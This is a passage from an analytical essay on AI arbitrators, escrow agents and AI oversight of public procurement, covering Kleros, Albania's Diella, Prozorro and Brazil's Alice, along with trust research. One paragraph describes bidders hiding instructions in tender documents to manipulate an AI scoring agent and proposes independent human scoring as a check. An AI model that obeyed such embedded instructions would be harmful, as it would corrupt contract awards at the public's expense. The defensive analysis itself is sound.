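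National laws differ on whether an arbitrator must be human. French law requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be natural persons, and Dutch law has a similar rule. Many other statutes refer only to "arbitrators", because their drafters had no reason to be more specific.

The main law on arbitration in cross-border trade is the New York Convention of 1958, under which more than 170 countries have agreed to enforce one another's awards. It doesn't define an arbitrator as human. But a court may refuse to enforce an award if the loser could not present its case, if the tribunal or procedure departed from what the parties had agreed, or if enforcement would violate the country's own public policy. Parties who had clearly chosen an AI arbitrator would have a good answer to the second objection. They could not control the third, because each country's judges decide what its public policy is,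 so an AI's award might be enforceable in one country but not in another.

The European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk any AI system that helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, and it treats similar uses in alternative dispute resolution the same way. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The Act's preamble states that the final decision must remain a human activity, but the preamble guides interpretation and is not binding by itself. The suppliers' duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

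For now, in practice, a person has to sign the award and do enough of the work that the signature isn't a formality. Parties who want no person involved can avoid calling the process arbitration. Many legal systems let them agree that a third party's finding on, say, the quality of the goods will settle what one owes the other, as companies do when they ask an accountant to set the price of a business. The finding binds them as a contract term, not as an arbitral award, so the New York Convention doesn't apply to it. That may not matter much if someone neutral already holds the money.

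### Deciders who hold the money

Software already settles many small disputes. Colin Rule, who ran eBay's dispute system, says it handled around 60 million disputes a year, about 90% of them without any staff. Enforcement is rarely in question because the platform can move the money itself. State courts have been more cautious. British Columbia's online Civil Resolution Tribunal uses software to guide people through small claims, but a human member decides the cases that don't settle. In 2019, Estonia was reported to be building a "robot judge" for small claims, but its justice ministry later denied it.

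Kleros tries to settle disputes as eBay does, but without a company in charge. Since 2018 it has run on Ethereum as a set of smart contracts that other contracts can name as their arbitrator. People who want to be jurors stake some of its tokens, and a program draws a jury at random, favouring those with larger stakes. The jurors read the evidence and vote, and the escrow contract pays the winning side. Jurors in the majority share the fees and the stakes that the minority loses. Many of its cases have been about whether an entry belongs on an online list, which is a simpler question than whether a machine is shoddy.

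Kleros uses Schelling's idea that people who can't confer will often settle on the most obvious answer, and its design depends on that answer being the true one. If three jurors each stake 20 and share 15 in fees, a unanimous vote earns each of them 5. If the vote splits two to one, the juror in the minority loses the 20, and the other two split it along with the fees, earning 17.5 each.

Suppose you are a juror and notice that the seller's delivery record is forged. You think each of the other two jurors has only a 20% chance of noticing. If you vote for the buyer, there is a 64% chance that both vote against you, and you lose 7 on average. If you vote for the seller, you earn 8. The scheme rewards you for predicting the other jurors' votes, so it rewards voting for the truth only when the truth is easy to see. The buyer can appeal and point out the forgery, but each appeal needs a jury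 of twice the previous size plus one, which somebody has to pay for.

Language models might make this worse. The easiest way for a juror to predict how the others will vote is to ask the model they are probably using. Three jurors who did so would agree and collect their fees even if the model was wrong.

Bribing jurors can also cost nothing. In 2015 Buterin described an attack on voting schemes of this type. In the example, the seller publicly promises 26 to any juror who votes for the seller and ends up in the minority. If the other two jurors vote for the buyer, you earn 5 by joining them and 6 by dissenting, since you lose 20 and collect 26. If they vote for the seller, you earn more by joining them. If they split, you earn 17.5 either way. So voting for the seller is never worse, and if all three jurors reason this way, the seller wins and pays nothing. Nobody would believe such a promise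 in an ordinary courtroom, but a smart contract holding the 26 makes it credible. The contract needs to hold only 26 because at most one of three jurors can be in the minority.

Appeals go to larger juries, which raises the sum a briber must lock up, and many jurors would presumably refuse the bribe. A rich attacker could also buy enough tokens to fill the juries, much as an attacker bought a majority of votes in Build Finance.

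A court can back a Kleros ruling if a human arbitrator adopts it. In 2021 a Mexican court enforced an award in a rent dispute where the arbitrator had referred the question to a Kleros jury and adopted its answer.

### Where the courts are corrupt or slow

Suppose an AI arbitrator never makes a mistake, and the seller has taken the 100 and sent nothing. The buyer soon has an award but still has no money. The lawsuit in the first section recovered the money 52% of the time, short of the 60% needed to deter the seller. A flawless arbitrator makes two of the lawsuit's four steps certain, proving the case and winning it. An honest judge must still confirm the award, and somebody must still collect the money. If each of those steps succeeds 85% of the time, the buyer recovers the money 72% of the time.

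So in a country with mediocre courts, better arbitration could be enough to make the trade safe. But if only half the judges are honest, the chance falls to about 43%, and no improvement in the arbitrator can raise it. Delay has a similar effect. If the buyer is certain to win but collecting takes three years, at an interest rate of 20% a year, the 100 that the seller must eventually repay is worth about 58 today. That is less than the 60 the seller saves by not delivering, so cheating is still profitable.

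The New York Convention can help buyers get around bad local courts. If a seller has a bank account in a country whose courts work, the buyer can enforce an arbitration award against that account there. This helps buyers who deal with exporters and large firms, but it does little for two people in the same town who own nothing elsewhere.

Where courts are slow, the arbitrator's ruling has to control the money. If an escrow account already holds the disputed money and pays it out as the arbitrator rules, the winner doesn't need a judge to confirm the ruling, and the loser must go to court to challenge it. The court's slowness then protects the ruling, whether it was right or wrong. Domain name disputes have worked this way since 1999. When a trademark owner wins a complaint about a web address, the company that registered the address transfers it after ten business days unless the loser sues.

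A corrupt judge can still order whoever holds the money to surrender it, so the holder needs to be outside that judge's reach or be a program that no court order can override. The deposit also limits how much the buyer can collect without a court. If the machine catches fire and does 300 of damage to the buyer's workshop, the arbitrator can award 300, but the account contains only 100, and the buyer has to go back to the local judge for the rest.

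## Could an AI agent oversee public procurement?

An AI agent that oversees public procurement has to find cheating itself, whereas an escrow agent or an arbitrator can wait for someone to complain. When a public body buys a road, a crooked deal may benefit both the official and the winning firm, while the taxpayers who lose from it never see the bids.

People can cheat at every stage of a public tender. A tender normally begins with a notice that describes what the public body wants, the conditions bidders must meet and often the most it will pay. Firms send bids, a committee excludes those that don't meet the conditions, and the best remaining bid wins. Afterwards the two sides may amend the contract, and the firm delivers and gets paid.

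### How people rig tenders, and what software can see

An official who has already chosen the winner can write conditions that only that firm can meet. A hospital might demand a scanner that weighs between 412 and 415 kilograms, when only one maker's does. Signs of this include a condition that almost no similar tender contains, a very short deadline or a single bid. A language model can read thousands of notices and flag the unusual ones. It can't tell whether the hospital has a legitimate reason for the condition, such as a weak floor, so a person still has to ask.

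Rival firms can also agree on who will win, with the others submitting bids meant to lose. Software is good at detecting this collusion because it changes the pattern of bids. When a cartel selling frozen perch to the US military collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled, according to a 2006 study by Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues. In 2019 Martin Huber and David Imhof trained a program on such patterns in Swiss construction tenders, and it correctly classified about 84% of the tenders as rigged or competitive.

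Kei Kawai and Jun Nakabayashi found a cleaner test in Japanese public works, where firms bid again if every bid exceeds a secret ceiling. If the two lowest bids in the first round are almost equal and the firms are competing honestly, they should swap places about half the time in the second. In the Japanese data, the same firm nearly always bid lowest again, as it would if the others had agreed to stay above it. A cartel that knows about these tests can vary its bids to pass them.

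Cheating through contract amendments after the award is visible only if somebody publishes them. Ukrainian law let a supplier and a public buyer raise a unit price by up to 10% when market prices moved, and some gas and electricity suppliers won contracts with very low bids and then obtained one increase after another. Five increases of 10% raise a price of 100 to 161. Published amendments won't reveal a builder who lays 15 centimetres of gravel and bills for 20, because the paperwork will be in order and someone would have to dig to find the shortfall.

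Threats leave the least evidence in procurement records. A firm that doesn't bid because someone threatened its owner looks the same in the records as a firm that was too busy to bid. A rival that appeals against many tenders and then withdraws every appeal at once is more suspicious, but software can only flag the withdrawal, not determine whether a threat caused it.

Much of the useful evidence is outside the tender. Transparency International Georgia describes a payment of tens of thousands of lari to the ruling party's account one day before the award of a contract worth millions. Anyone can spot such a payment by matching donations with contract awards. In the Philippines, Rappler journalists analysed nearly 20,000 public works contracts linked to public officials, according to Open Contracting Partnership's *Contracts, Data and Investigations*.

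### Albania's AI minister

Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and is under pressure to deal with corruption first. In January 2025 its National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the government's digital systems, launched a chatbot called Diella to help people use the state's online services. AKSHI wrote Diella's scripts and used a language model from OpenAI, supplied through Microsoft's cloud service.

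On 11 September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, an AI system, would join the cabinet, in charge of procurement. According to Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), it would assess each bid independently and help make Albania's tenders "100% free of corruption". When Rama presented Diella to parliament a week later, opposition members banged on their desks and the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a human was still legally accountable for it.

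Prosecutors were meanwhile investigating AKSHI. On 16 December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecution, SPAK, announced that AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy were under house arrest and that two businessmen were wanted. Tirana Times' *Secret tenders, violence and kidnappings* (2025), which republishes an investigation by the Balkan reporting network BIRN, sets out how the prosecutors think the group rigged AKSHI's tenders:

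- Officials declared tenders secret, or demanded security clearances for work that involved no classified information. One such tender was for the civil aviation authority. Few firms had the clearances.
- They disqualified cheaper rivals for failing these conditions.
- On 12 August 2025, a month before Diella's promotion, men posing as investigators kidnapped a businessman who kept appealing against the conditions and the results, and forced him to withdraw his appeals.

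The way officials set price ceilings also invited abuse. They asked several companies what a job should cost and used the average, and those same companies then bid for the job. Suppose the job is worth 100 and three colluding firms quote 130, 140 and 150. The ceiling becomes 140, and a winning bid of 133 looks like a 5% saving.

An incorruptible assessor of bids would not have stopped most of this. If the notice requires a clearance that only the favoured firm holds, a faithful assessor excludes everyone else and awards that firm the contract, as the people who wrote the notice intended. It would also have accepted the 133. Company accounts held better clues. One firm that prosecutors suspect of being a shell reported revenue of 242 million lek (more than €2 million) in its first three and a half months and kept 96% of it as profit before tax.

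By August 2026 the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relays reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, was accused along with her deputy and two technology company owners, but nobody had been indicted. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's own development. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!* reports that one of the two wanted businessmen was arrested at the end of August. Karçanaj was still under investigation on 3 November, according to the same paper's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. By then the High Court had replaced her house arrest with a duty to report to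 the police twice a month, and she could not leave the country.

The case is a poor test of AI in procurement because Diella has not been assessing bids. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which relays a New York Times article, describes a system that helps people apply for government services and might later assess bids. Applying online probably reduces petty bribery, since there is no clerk to pay. Koha also reports a German think tank's view that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial, but this seems inconsistent with a system that was not yet assessing bids. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

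The government now describes a smaller role for AI in procurement. Earlier, 24 Orë's *Rama* reported that the prime minister was aiming for a procurement process run entirely through AI. On 17 November 2026, Rama presented a new model of central purchasing (*Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve*, 2026). Technology will support every step, but decision-making "will remain human", according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency. Fourteen months after Diella's appointment, Rama said work on the new electronic system was ready to start.

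Under the plan, Diella will keep a file on each business, drawn from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to collect certificates. It will also oversee the drafting of specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. This addresses the alleged problems with the AKSHI tenders better than the original promise did, since those tenders allegedly went wrong in the specifications and price ceilings, before anyone assessed a bid. Whether it helps depends on what happens when Diella flags a problem and the official proceeds anyway, and the government has not fully explained how the oversight will work. Until it publishes those rules, bidders have no stated policy to check, regardless of who runs the software.

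Rama also argued that Albanian procurement is cleaner than its reputation. Procedures negotiated without a prior notice fell from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and 23% of contracts in 2025 had a single bidder, against 32.3% in the European Union. Both figures are encouraging if the counts are right, but neither would have revealed the alleged scheme. A tender in which officials reject a cheaper rival still counts as having two bidders, and a small order for chairs counts as much as a national database in a percentage of contracts.

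### Ukraine's open records

After the revolution of 2014, volunteers and officials in Ukraine built Prozorro, an electronic procurement system that became compulsory for public bodies in August 2016. A central database holds every tender, and private marketplaces compete to bring in bidders. In the standard procedure, bidders lower their prices over three rounds of an online auction and the software ranks the bidders. Afterwards, anyone can read the contract, its amendments and all the bids, including the losing ones.

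The public body then checks the lowest bidder's documents and may disqualify it, so officials keep some discretion. They also still write the specifications. Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder (2019) evaluated the reform and found some signs of more bidders and lower prices, but not in every comparison. Prozorro's headline savings are less reliable than that evaluation because they compare the final price with the buyer's own estimate, which an official can inflate as easily as Albania's bidders could inflate theirs.

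Open records are useful only if somebody reads them. In 2016, Transparency International Ukraine set up Dozorro, a website where bidders and activists report suspicious tenders and volunteers follow them up. In 2018 it added software trained on experts' verdicts on about 3,500 tenders. The organisation reported that the software found 26% more cases of unjustified winners, 37% more groundless disqualifications and 298% more possible collusion. These figures come from the tool's makers and count suspected cases, some of which will have been innocent. The large increase for collusion is plausible, though, because collusion shows up across many tenders and volunteers usually read one at a time.

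A model that learns from verdicts is also harder to evade than a published list of warning signs. If software flags every tender with a deadline under ten days, officials will soon set deadlines of eleven. But a bidder wrongly flagged by the model may never find out why, which would be unacceptable if it could lose the contract because of the flag alone.

Oversight fails when contracts are secret. In January 2023 a Ukrainian journalist revealed that the defence ministry had agreed to pay 17 hryvnias each for eggs that cost about 7 in Kyiv's shops. Wartime rules had kept the contract secret, and once the price was known, the problem was obvious without software. Ukraine later required the ministry to publish prices for food and other non-lethal supplies. Military secrecy is sometimes necessary, but the AKSHI allegations suggest that an overseer should treat an unexplained claim of secrecy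 as a warning sign.

### Brazil's audit robots

Brazil's federal comptroller's office developed a tool called Alice, short for the Portuguese for "analysis of tenders and notices", in the mid-2010s, and the Federal Court of Accounts also uses it. Every day, Alice scans new notices on the federal purchasing site for warning signs and sends alerts to government auditors. A related tool, Adele, checks online auctions for bidders who share owners or an internet address.

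Alice's main strength is that it can alert auditors before anyone signs a contract. An auditor can then get an unreasonable condition deleted without having to prove a bribe or recover any money. The comptroller's office credits the tool with the suspension or cancellation of tenders worth billions of reais. That total exaggerates the benefit, because the public body usually still needs the goods and runs the tender again, and the saving is then only the difference between the two prices. The total also doesn't show how many rigged tenders the tool missed.

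### What audits do to corruption

Nobody seems to have run a large randomised trial of an AI overseer, but trials of human audits show how much a better overseer could hope to achieve. Benjamin Olken's experiment, published in 2007, covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build publicly funded roads. Some villages learned in advance that the central audit agency was certain to audit them, compared with the usual chance of about 4%. Olken then sent engineers to dig samples from the finished roads, estimate the materials and labour used, and price them locally. He measured missing money as the difference between that estimate and the village's reported spending.

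Making an audit certain cut the share of spending that went missing from roughly 28% to 20%. Encouraging villagers to attend meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average. Officials in audited villages responded by giving more of the paid work to relatives. Across the villages, most of the theft came from overstating quantities, which neighbours find harder to notice than inflated prices. An AI agent that compared invoices with market prices would also have missed most of the theft.

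Brazil has chosen municipalities for federal audits by public lottery since 2003, so researchers can fairly compare places with and without an audit. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and raised the chance of subsequent legal action by 20%. They attributed most of the reduction to fear of legal and other penalties, and relatively little to fear of the voters. In a separate experiment, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) found that temporarily raising the yearly risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points cut the share of local purchases with irregularities by about 15 points.

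The lottery also produced good training data. Ash, Galletta and Giommoni trained a model to predict corruption from municipal budgets and estimated that using it to choose audits could uncover almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as the lottery, with the same number of audits. Some audits should still be assigned by lottery. If the model chose them all, its future training data would cover only municipalities it had flagged, and mayors who learned to produce innocent-looking budgets could avoid audits.

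Audits can also make procurement less competitive. In Chile, Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz found that audited bodies afterwards ran fewer auctions and signed more contracts directly. Auctions have more rules than direct purchases, which gave auditors more chances to find fault, so officials learned to avoid auctions. An AI agent that checked every rule in every auction would make this worse unless it examined direct contracts just as closely.

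### Flagging, scoring and awarding

Alice flags tenders and leaves the rest to people. Rama originally promised an agent that would score bids and perhaps award contracts too. These jobs have very different requirements.

| The agent's job | Data it needs | Law it needs | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag suspicious tenders | Notices, bids, company owners, amendments and payments that software can read | Access to the records, and somebody with a duty to answer each flag | An auditor's time, or a rigged tender that goes ahead as it would have anyway |
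| Score bids | Complete bids, and criteria that give the same result twice | Published criteria and weights, reasons for the losers, and a right to a review | The wrong firm may win unless the committee notices |
| Award contracts | All of the above, with proof that the winner exists and can deliver | A public body that answers for the award in court and can cancel it | The public is bound to a bad contract |

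Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 tenders are rigged, and the software flags 80% of the rigged ones and 10% of the clean ones. It would flag 80 rigged tenders and 90 clean ones. These flags would be very useful to an auditor, since almost half of the flagged tenders would be rigged, compared with one in ten overall. Automatically excluding the flagged bidders would be a serious mistake, because most of the excluded firms would be innocent.

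Auditors also have to act on what the software flags. Say a rigged contract gives the official and the builder 30 to share, and if caught they lose the 30 and pay a fine. If the software flags 80% of rigged tenders and auditors pursue a quarter of the flags, the chance of getting caught is 20%, and the fine has to be at least 120 to remove the profit. Perfect software would lower that minimum to 90 if auditors still pursued a quarter of the flags. Pursuing three-quarters of the flags from the original software would lower it to 20. Ukrainian law helps by listing automatic risk indicators among the grounds on which the state audit service can open a review.

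Scoring bids is easy when only price counts, and Prozorro's auction already does it with arithmetic, but scoring quality is harder. Suppose price carries 60 points and quality 40. Firm A bids 100 and gets 70% for quality, so it scores 60 + 28 = 88. Firm B bids 110 and gets 85%, so it scores 54.5 + 34 = 88.5 and wins. If the agent had given B 83% for quality, A would have won. Few people could defend a difference of two percentage points in court, and rewording the question often changes a model's score by more than that.

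Bidders also write the documents that the agent reads, so they can hide instructions in them, as a dishonest seller can in delivery papers. They have more reason to do so, because a road contract is worth much more than the sale of one machine. It would be safer for a human committee to score the bids in writing first and for the agent to score them separately afterwards. A large gap between the scores would prompt a review, so a bribed committee or a manipulated agent would escape review only if the other gave similar scores.

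If an AI agent awards contracts, losing bidders have nobody to question unless the law names a responsible official, as Albania's decree did in general terms. European procurement rules, which Albania is adopting, require the buyer to tell losing bidders why they lost and normally to wait at least ten days before signing, so that they can challenge the result. An agent could do both, but the reasons it gave would have to be the real grounds for the decision, and a language model's explanation of its decision may not give the real grounds.

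Removing officials' discretion also has drawbacks. Bosio, Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer (2022) compared procurement laws and practice across 187 countries and found that stricter rules were associated with better results only where the public sector was weak. Capable officials use their discretion to reject a cheap firm that they know builds badly. The argument for letting software decide is therefore strongest in places like those where Olken worked, but the records the software would depend on are often least reliable there.

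Automatic awards make most sense for standard goods such as printer paper, where nobody can easily tailor the specification to favour one firm and the lowest bid is the best one. The system could award the contract to the lowest bidder after ten days unless an official published a reason to stop it. Officials could still reject a firm that had delivered mouldy paper the year before, but an office that blocked awards every month would stand out in the data.

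## Would people who distrust institutions rely on an AI intermediary?

As the first section showed, a buyer who is less than 71% sure that an escrow agent is honest won't pay it, so suspicion alone can make an honest agent useless. A commitment device therefore needs people's trust as well as sound engineering, and most of the evidence on whether people would trust an AI in this role is indirect.

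### What the surveys found

The most encouraging figures come from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that consults the public about AI. It surveyed more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above chatbots.

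The 58% figure reflects a comparison between AI and politicians, so it doesn't show whether people trust AI enough to rely on it. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that the question was whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. Someone who gives politicians a 20% chance of acting honestly and a chatbot 40% would say yes, but shouldn't pay 100 into an escrow account that the chatbot controls. The sample also probably leans towards keen AI users, since participants answered through an online, AI-enabled system and two-thirds of them used AI for emotional support at least once a month.

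Among the same people, about 55% trusted chatbots and 34% trusted the AI companies that make them. That gap is far too large to be chance in survey rounds of about 1,000 people. A company can change its chatbot whenever it likes, but many respondents may never have considered the two together.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, found less enthusiasm when it asked about AI in government. It listed six good outcomes, such as lower costs and fair treatment, and asked how confident people were of each. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) reports that 35% were confident of none and 22% of five or six. People had more confidence that AI would improve services (43%) than that it would treat people fairly (35%) or that governments would be open about using it (34%). The low confidence in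 fair treatment is a problem for AI arbitrators and procurement auditors, because fairness is their main selling point.

The two surveys can both be right, because the government would control its own AI. People who trust their government were more optimistic about its use of AI. On average, those who expected it to regulate new technology properly were confident of 0.75 more of the six outcomes than similar people who didn't, the largest difference the survey found. A builder who thinks ministers are corrupt therefore has little reason to trust an AI minister like Albania's any more. People who feared discrimination or had money worries were also more sceptical than average, though they may need a fair intermediary most.

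The pattern disappears when countries are compared. A majority trusts the national government in only eight of the 33 OECD countries surveyed, according to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026). Among those eight, Iceland and Norway were two of the countries where more than 40% of people had low confidence in government AI, while people in Korea and Switzerland were unusually positive about it. In Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania, where trust in government is far below the OECD average of 40%, 37% of people were confident of none of the outcomes, almost the same share as in the OECD. Living in a low-trust country doesn't seem to draw people to AI or put them off it. However, these were mostly online surveys, and up to a quarter of respondents were neutral or didn't know. The question also didn't cover intermediaries that the state doesn't run.

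### When people choose the machine

Experiments that let people choose between a human and a machine seem to contradict each other. In the first study in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022), 118 people imagined applying for a job and chose whether an experienced manager or an AI would make the decision. They rated the AI as more impartial, but most chose the manager, and on average they thought a person would give them a better chance. One complained that a machine wouldn't take their charm into account.

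In the second experiment, 369 people chose between an AI that ignored traits such as race and class and a human biased about those traits. The researchers varied whom the bias favoured. In the third, 318 people imagined a job interview after reading that others in their profession respected or looked down on them. The table compares these results with those of *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), in which people chose who would divide money they had earned.

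| Decision | The human alternative | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | An experienced manager | 23% |
| Jobs, layoffs, loans and university places | Biased in your favour | 37% |
| | Biased, but you don't know which way | 63% |
| | Biased against you | 81% |
| Job interview | From a profession that respects you | 19% |
| | From a profession that looks down on you | 41% |
| Dividing earnings | A stranger with no stake | 63% |

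Much of the difference depends on who the human alternative is. People prefer a competent professional to a machine, but prefer a machine to someone who is prejudiced against them. The interview experiment weakened the preference for a human without reversing it, perhaps because a profession's low opinion is a vaguer threat than an interviewer's known prejudice. These choices were also hypothetical, and people may choose differently when a real job is at stake.

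In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, pairs drawn from 212 participants, nearly all students, earned tokens worth real money through luck, effort and talent, then chose either an uninvolved person or an algorithm to divide the tokens. For some pairs, the person could see which of two paintings each player preferred, a common way to create favouritism in the laboratory. This hardly changed the share who chose the algorithm, so fear of bias can't explain the result. The algorithm imitated the judgements of 506 people in an earlier survey, so participants may have preferred a crowd's idea of fairness to one stranger's.

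Once participants saw the results, they rated human decisions about a quarter of a point higher than AI decisions on a seven-point scale. They most disliked divisions that followed no recognisable principle, and rated these about 1.4 points less fair whether a human or an AI had made them. They tolerated principles they disagreed with. An arbitrator that interprets the same clause in different ways might therefore lose people's confidence faster than one that is consistently strict.

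People seem more willing to accept AI in escrow, arbitration and procurement, which mostly involve applying existing rules. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) ran five studies of companies that had either an AI or a person enforce ethical rules. Participants knew that cheating would be profitable. In the third study, 299 people read about a bank. Those who read that an AI enforced the rules rated the bank 5.24 out of 7, compared with 4.21 for those who read that a person did. They also suspected the AI less of having ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36), and the researchers think this explains the preference.

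The fourth study did not confirm that explanation. The researchers told some of the 601 participants that the enforcer had previously put profit before ethics. If suspicion about motives fully explained the AI's advantage, the advantage should have vanished, but it stayed about the same, at roughly 0.3 points. In the fifth study, 302 people marked on a scale from 0 to 100 whether a person or an AI would act more ethically, with 100 meaning the AI. The average was 46.9 for enforcing rules and 34.5 for writing them. Both are below the midpoint, so people leaned towards the human even for enforcement when comparing the two directly. The earlier studies showed each person only one enforcer and mostly measured willingness to buy, which is very different from trusting an AI with one's own money.

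Other studies suggest more reasons why the results vary. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that consumers preferred algorithms in a range of scenarios, mainly because of cost, speed and accuracy. But Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found in 2018 that people preferred humans to make moral decisions in law, medicine, driving and war. Benjamin Chen and colleagues found that people thought AI judges less fair than human ones, but that a hearing and understandable reasons narrowed the gap. In *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, participants preferred an AI's judgement to a human's only when the AI excused an employee for refusing to help a selfish colleague and the human condemned the refusal.

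The second experiment by Claudy and colleagues suggests that the side the judge favours has the least reason to agree to an AI arbitrator. If the two sides choose independently at the rates in the table, and both know whom the judge favours, they both pick the AI 30% of the time (0.81 × 0.37). If neither knows, they both pick it 40% of the time (0.63 × 0.63). This is one more reason to choose the AI arbitrator in the original contract, before anyone knows which judge would hear the case.

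### Trusting an agent that doesn't deserve it

None of these participants could check what the AI would do. Their answers measure whether they trusted the agent, not whether it deserved that trust, which depends on how it behaves and who can change it. For example, even if people believe that AI has no ulterior motives, the firm running it may well have some, and Claudy and colleagues didn't ask about the people behind the AI.

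Misplaced trust in software can do great harm. The OECD's chapter on AI describes the British Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors pursued hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters because a faulty accounting system showed money missing. It also cites a Dutch system that led to false fraud accusations against 26,000 families.

Suppose half the available escrow agents steal deposits, and a buyer gains 40 by using an honest agent and loses 100 by using a thief. Buyers who are 80% sure that each agent is honest will use them all and lose an average of 30 per trade. Buyers who are only 60% sure will use none and miss the gains from honest agents. If buyers instead used only agents that passed a test rejecting 90% of thieves and 10% of honest agents, they would gain an average of 13 per agent tested. A campaign to make people trust AI more could therefore leave them worse off, whereas a test that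 helps them tell honest agents from thieves would make their trust useful.

People at least respond to an AI's bad record. In the fourth study by Nyilasy and colleagues, willingness to buy fell from 4.85 to 3.49 when people learned that the AI had put profit first. The same news about a person reduced it by almost exactly as much.

### What happens to trust between people

Even if the agent is honest and everyone uses it, buyers and sellers might come to trust each other less, because being policed can make people less generous. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in 2006. One player had 120 points and could give up any number of them, and the other received two points for each one given up. The receiver could either leave the giver free to choose or set a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group.

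| Minimum available | Average given when the receiver imposed it | Average given when the receiver didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 28.7 |

Setting a minimum lowered the total given in every group, and a minimum of 5 halved it. If givers were purely selfish, they would give nothing unless forced, so a minimum should have raised the total. Many givers took the minimum as a sign of distrust. In the trade, a seller who resents the escrow agent might deliver a machine that just passes the check and not help install it.

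Later experiments make this less worrying. In 2012 Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two lower minimums with 476 people. The hidden costs appeared again, but they were usually too small to outweigh the benefits of control. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found in 2011 that they disappeared when the control wasn't aimed at one particular person. A marketplace that puts every sale through escrow should therefore offend sellers less than a buyer who demands it from one seller. There is also little goodwill to lose between people who otherwise wouldn't trade.

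Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck found a different danger in a 2001 experiment on contracts that courts enforced only some of the time. People kept their contracts when enforcement was strong and learned to keep them when it was weak, but they were least likely to keep them when it was middling. To see why, suppose a cheated buyer in the trade recovers the 100 with some probability.

| Chance of recovery | Cheating earns the seller | Delivering earns | Confidence the buyer needs |
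|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 56% |
| 90% | 10 | 40 | 20% |

When the chance of enforcement is 10%, buyers deal only with sellers they have good reason to trust, so sellers benefit from a good reputation. At 90%, cheating is unprofitable. At 50%, buyers are willing to deal with sellers they know little about, but cheating is still more profitable than delivering, so dishonest sellers prosper. An AI escrow agent that forgers can often fool would fall in this middle range and could make a market less honest than it was without one.

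Vague rules may add to the problem. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), participants reported private die rolls for money, knowing that either a person or a machine might check the report. They cheated more against the machine when the checking rules were unclear, but about equally against both when they knew how the checking worked. This is another reason for an AI intermediary to publish its policy.

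Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found in 2002 that people who cooperated under binding contracts credited the contract rather than their partner, and that trust fell once the contracts were removed. Similarly, a buyer who has received a hundred parcels through escrow may have learned that escrow works without coming to trust sellers any more than before.

Some evidence points the other way, including the Italian and Kosovan market experiment in the first section, where trading under better institutions raised trust. Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand reported in 2016 that people who had just played games that rewarded cooperation were more generous and trusting towards strangers in later games that didn't. Online platforms can widen trust too. When Bruno Abrahao and colleagues had 8,906 Airbnb users play an investment game, people favoured partners who resembled them, but a good reputation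 on the site could outweigh a lack of resemblance. However, those partners had a visible record, and the trust may not extend to a stranger at the market. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether escrow itself makes people more trusting elsewhere.

An escrow agent could be designed to help buyers learn more about sellers. If the agent holds the whole price, even a thief will deliver, so buyers learn nothing about the seller from delivery. Suppose that after several good trades the agent pays the seller 50 in advance and holds the other 50. A seller who delivers still earns 40, which is 10 less than one who takes the 50 and disappears, so delivery is now evidence of honesty, or at least of caring about future business. The buyer risks 50 instead of 100 and needs to be 56% sure that the seller will deliver. With an advance below 40, the buyer would again learn nothing, because even a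 thief would earn more by delivering.

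## Who controls the agent, and what keeps the controller honest?

An escrow agent that holds back half the price can help buyers learn which sellers to trust, but only if the people who control the agent let it follow its rules. Several parties usually control an AI intermediary, and most of them never deal with the buyer or seller. For example, an escrow firm might rent a language model from its developer, run its own software in a cloud company's data centre and keep buyers' money in a smart contract.

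| Controller | What they can change | Would the buyer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | How the model behaves, and whether it is available | A shutdown, yes. Quiet retraining, probably not |
| The host of the computers | Which model runs, and which of its answers counts | Not without attestation or a repeat run |
| The author of the instructions | How the agent treats doubtful cases | Only if outsiders can see the instructions that are running |
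| The holder of the administrator key | The rules for moving the money | Yes on a public blockchain, but perhaps after the money has gone |
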